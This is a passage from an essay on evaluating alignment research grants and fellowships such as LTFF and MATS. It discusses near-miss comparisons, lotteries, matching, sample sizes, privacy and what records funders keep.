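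But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations, so the grants changed people's careers without measurably changing their research. An alignment study could easily miss this difference, because training programmes usually report how many alumni work in the field, which is also the main outcome Thomas-Walters proposes. A grant could help someone get a job at Anthropic without affecting the quality of their work, so a study would need to measure research as well as employment.

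Similarly, Stavropoulou and Viney cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, who found that a grant of about $1.7 million from the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) led to only one extra publication over the next five years. A likely reason is that scientists whom the NIH rejects look for money elsewhere and continue their research, which is harder for independent alignment researchers.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* may also have found an unusually large effect. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the analysis on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders. Overall, 26% of applicants who won early funding won funding again later, compared with 15% of those who missed out early but won later. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 11-point gap seems to come from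 selection bias, as in the invented example of 100 applicants.

The replication also explains an odd earlier finding that narrowly rejected scientists who apply again are later cited more than narrow winners. The replication found the same pattern among people who reapplied, but it disappeared when the team included everyone near the cutoff. Weaker scientists had probably given up after being rejected but kept applying after winning. A study that followed only the rejected alignment researchers who still post on LessWrong would make the same mistake and underestimate the effect of grants.

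Few alignment funders have a cutoff as clean as the Dutch one. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied NIH training awards and concluded that regression discontinuity does not fit many science funders. The method does not work properly when administrators can fund someone over an applicant with a better score.

In summer 2026, MATS used a numerical cutoff to determine which applicants mentors would consider, but it found that mentors almost never ranked people who scored just above it. Those people were therefore hardly more likely to get a place than people just below the cutoff, so comparing the two groups would show almost no effect. The cutoff was also not strict. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked eight of 14 people who had failed the scored stage. The final decisions came from different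 mentors' separate lists, with no common score, so comparing neighbours on each mentor's list would work better.

LTFF's managers also scored applications, and the fund's bar rose between 2022 and late 2023. Some people it funded in 2022 had scores that would have led to rejection in late 2023. An evaluator could compare them with applicants who were turned down in late 2023 with the same scores. Because the job market also changed, the evaluator would need to compare how applicants with very high or very low scores fared in each year, since the change in the bar didn't affect them.

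### A lottery among close applicants

A funder that can't rank its middling applicants could choose among them at random. With 20 grants and 100 applicants, it might fund the 10 applicants it is sure about, reject 70, and award the other 10 grants by lottery among the remaining 20. It would announce this before anyone applied, then follow both the winners and the losers of the lottery.

Choosing grantees by lottery removes selection bias, including bias from qualities nobody recorded. Winners and losers will still differ by chance, but the difference shrinks as the funder repeats the lottery. The evaluator doesn't need accurate scores or assumptions about how success rises with them. Like a near-miss study, though, the lottery covers only applicants near the funding threshold, and losers may find money elsewhere.

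Rejecting applicants by chance may seem unfair. In the discussion of the audit, one commenter proposed giving the losers a certificate stating that they had qualified for the draw. This would be kind and might help them get hired. But if much of a grant's value comes from impressing employers, the certificate would give the losers part of the same benefit, and the study would underestimate the grant's effect.

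### Matching grantees with direct hires

None of these three designs shows whether independence is better than a job, because missing a grant doesn't give people in the comparison group a job. A lottery could show it if the losers were guaranteed a job, but few employers would agree to that. To estimate Y(I) − Y(E), an evaluator has to match grantees with people who looked similar at the time but were hired directly by a lab or safety organisation.

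In an invented example, 60 people start on grants and 60 start in jobs. Success means producing influential research within five years.

| | Grantees who succeed | Direct hires who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Had published before | 14 of 20 (70%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Had not published before | 16 of 40 (40%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Everyone | 30 of 60 (50%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |

The direct hires do slightly better overall, but only because more of them had already published. If the same share of hires as grantees had already published, 42% of the hires would have succeeded, 8 percentage points fewer than the grantees.

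When evaluators have more characteristics to match on, they often use weights instead. Stavropoulou and Viney estimated each finalist's chance of winning from age, past publications, earlier research income and several other characteristics. In the usual version of this method, a winner with chance p gets a weight of 1/p and a loser gets 1/(1 − p), so finalists count for more when their result was unlikely. After weighting, the two groups looked similar on everything the study had measured. But the council had also read the proposals, and weighting can't correct for differences in the proposals that the study didn't measure.

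This problem would be worse in alignment, because labs choose candidates using interviews and references from former supervisors, and an evaluator would see neither. Comparing only people who had both a grant and a job offer would help a lot, because they could all have taken either route. There would be few of them, and those who turn down a lab may differ in ambition or temperament from those who join, but this group's results would be the most informative about Y(I) − Y(E).

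The evaluator also has to keep people in the group where they started. Someone who spends a year on a grant and then joins Google DeepMind is still a grantee. Counting such people in the employed group would move the most successful grantees from one side of the comparison to the other.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose 60% of grantees succeed and 40% of similar people without grants do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a simple comparison needs

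n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95

people in each group. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Regression discontinuity needs more people than a randomized trial because everyone with a high score gets a grant, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the grant from that of the score. If half of the applicants get funding and success rises linearly with the score, the sample must be 2.75 times as large when the scores follow a bell curve and 4 times as large when they are evenly spread.

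| True success rates | Simple comparison, per group | Regression discontinuity, per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 260–380 |
| 55% and 45% | 389 | 1,070–1,560 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 1,566 | 4,310–6,260 |

A difference of 20 points would be a very large effect. The replication, which had 1,699 people in total, found a gap of about 2 points near the cutoff. Confirming a gap that small would take about 6,000 people in each group.

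Most alignment programmes accept far too few people for a study to detect even a large effect. For each programme, the table shows the smallest difference a study could reliably detect by comparing the people accepted with an equal number of near-miss applicants, if about half of them succeed. LASR Labs and ARENA are two smaller training programmes.

| Programme | People per group | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
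|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, one cohort | 16 | 44 |
| ML4Good, one bootcamp | 20 | 41 |
| ARENA, one cohort | 30 | 34 |
| MATS, summer 2026 waiting list | 63 | 24 |
| ML4Good, one year | 240 | 13 |

The last row shows how much repetition helps. ML4Good interviews about 40 people for each bootcamp and admits about 20. It runs about 12 bootcamps a year, so each year it turns down roughly 240 people it considered promising enough to interview.

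A small study can also miss a real effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) followed 149 junior medical researchers in Russia, of whom 24 had won grants, and found no benefit. With groups of that size, a study of success rates would often miss a difference of less than 30 percentage points. A funder should look at the range of effects that fit the data before deciding that its grants don't work.

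Several programmes could pool their data, but comparing all the fellows with all the near-miss applicants can produce a difference even if no programme has any effect. For example, suppose programme A attracts strong applicants, 80% of whom succeed whether or not they get in, and programme B attracts weaker ones, 20% of whom succeed either way. A contributes 40 fellows and 20 near-miss applicants, and B contributes 20 and 40. Together, 60% of the fellows succeed and 40% of the near-miss applicants do. The evaluator can avoid this error by calculating the difference within each programme first and then averaging those differences, giving more weight to the larger programmes.

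People who apply to several programmes also complicate pooling. About a fifth of the fellows in Christopher Clay's data had done more than one fellowship, so one programme's near-miss applicant may be another's fellow. Programmes would have to share some identifier to spot this. The pooled average would also show only whether such programmes tend to help, not which ones do.

LTFF may be large enough to study by itself. It paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and rejected about half of the applications that passed its initial screening, so it probably has records of a similar number of people it seriously considered but rejected. If a third of each group wanted to do independent alignment research, the study would have about 109 people per group, which is just enough to detect a 20-point effect. However, repeat grantees would reduce that number, and not everyone LTFF seriously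 considered came close to getting a grant.

### Objections from people who run programmes

Kidd objected most strongly to randomising. MATS depends on senior researchers who volunteer as mentors and choose their own fellows. He thought they would not accept fellows chosen at random, and that a slightly weaker cohort could do lasting harm by wasting mentors' time when human-level AI may be only a few years away. This is a good argument against randomising all of MATS's places, but a weaker one against choosing randomly between two applicants a mentor considers equally good. It hardly applies to personal grants, which take little of any mentor's time. The near-miss comparison also avoids the problem because it uses decisions mentors have already made.

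He also pointed out that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and leading research, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. A lottery that began now would produce results in 2028, and by then AI may be doing much of the work that junior researchers do today. A study of people who applied in 2022 could start immediately, with four years of outcomes to examine. But its findings would reflect the 2022 job market, so a funder would have to judge how much they still applied.

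Someone who has worked on selection for ML4Good argued that if the best 3 of 15 participants have more impact than the other 12 combined, the programme exists mainly for those 3, and comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th can't show how much it helped them. Another commenter asked whether rare, large successes would make a study at the cutoff understate a programme's impact. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants would probably have found a job in the field anyway, so a programme may make the most difference near the cutoff.

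Her reply is plausible for first jobs but less so for research. If a grant makes an outstanding researcher only slightly better, that could be worth more than several ordinary careers. A larger study wouldn't settle this either, because if grants doubled the chance of a major discovery from 1% to 2%, detecting the effect would take about 2,300 people in each group, nearly three times the number of grants LTFF has ever made. For the few best grantees, the only practical evidence is a careful history of each case.

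A near-miss study is still useful for deciding whether to fund ten more people, because those ten would come from just below the current cutoff. Early ratings of researchers are noisy, so that group probably also includes a few people who will become outstanding researchers.

Privacy is a more practical obstacle. Applicants gave their information to apply for a grant and didn't agree to have their careers tracked. Thomas-Walters thinks an organisation should either ask past applicants for fresh consent or document why its legitimate interest in the study justifies using their data. Thomas-Walters also recommends replacing names with codes and reporting no individual results. Asking for consent would bring back survivorship bias if only successful people agreed, so the funder should report how many people in each group refused. New applicants can give consent by ticking a box on the application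 form.

Another commenter worried that a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was good. The programme can prevent this by publishing a dated plan before anyone looks up the outcomes. The person who classifies those outcomes should not know who got a grant.

### A minimum record for a funder

A fund doesn't have to decide which study to run before it starts keeping the records that all of them need.

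| What to record | When |
|---|---|
| Every grant, with its amount, dates and purpose, under a code number if the grantee wants anonymity | When the fund pays it |
| Every applicant's score, the decision, and any job offers or other funding | On the day of the decision |
| The outcomes that count as success, and how to judge them | Before the first grant of the round |
| Each grantee's employers and major pieces of work, with dates | 18 months and five years later |
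| The same information for applicants who came close | 18 months and five years later |

The full list of grants lets anyone calculate best and worst cases for grantees whose outcomes are unknown. Dated affiliations show which papers came from the grant period, even if they carry a lab's name. Funders are most likely to leave out data on job offers, which any comparison with direct hires requires.

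None of this is expensive. One commenter on the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to fill in a survey. At that rate, surveying 190 people twice would cost $19,000, or about 2% of the Transformative AI Fund's initial budget of roughly $1 million. Lundin and his team could collect everything in the table starting with their first round.

Preserving LTFF's old files is more urgent because the fund is closing and its managers are moving to other work. The files cover nine years of grants and the people LTFF turned down, many of whom have now had time to succeed or fail. EA Funds would need to save the scores and rejected applications while someone still remembers what the scores meant.
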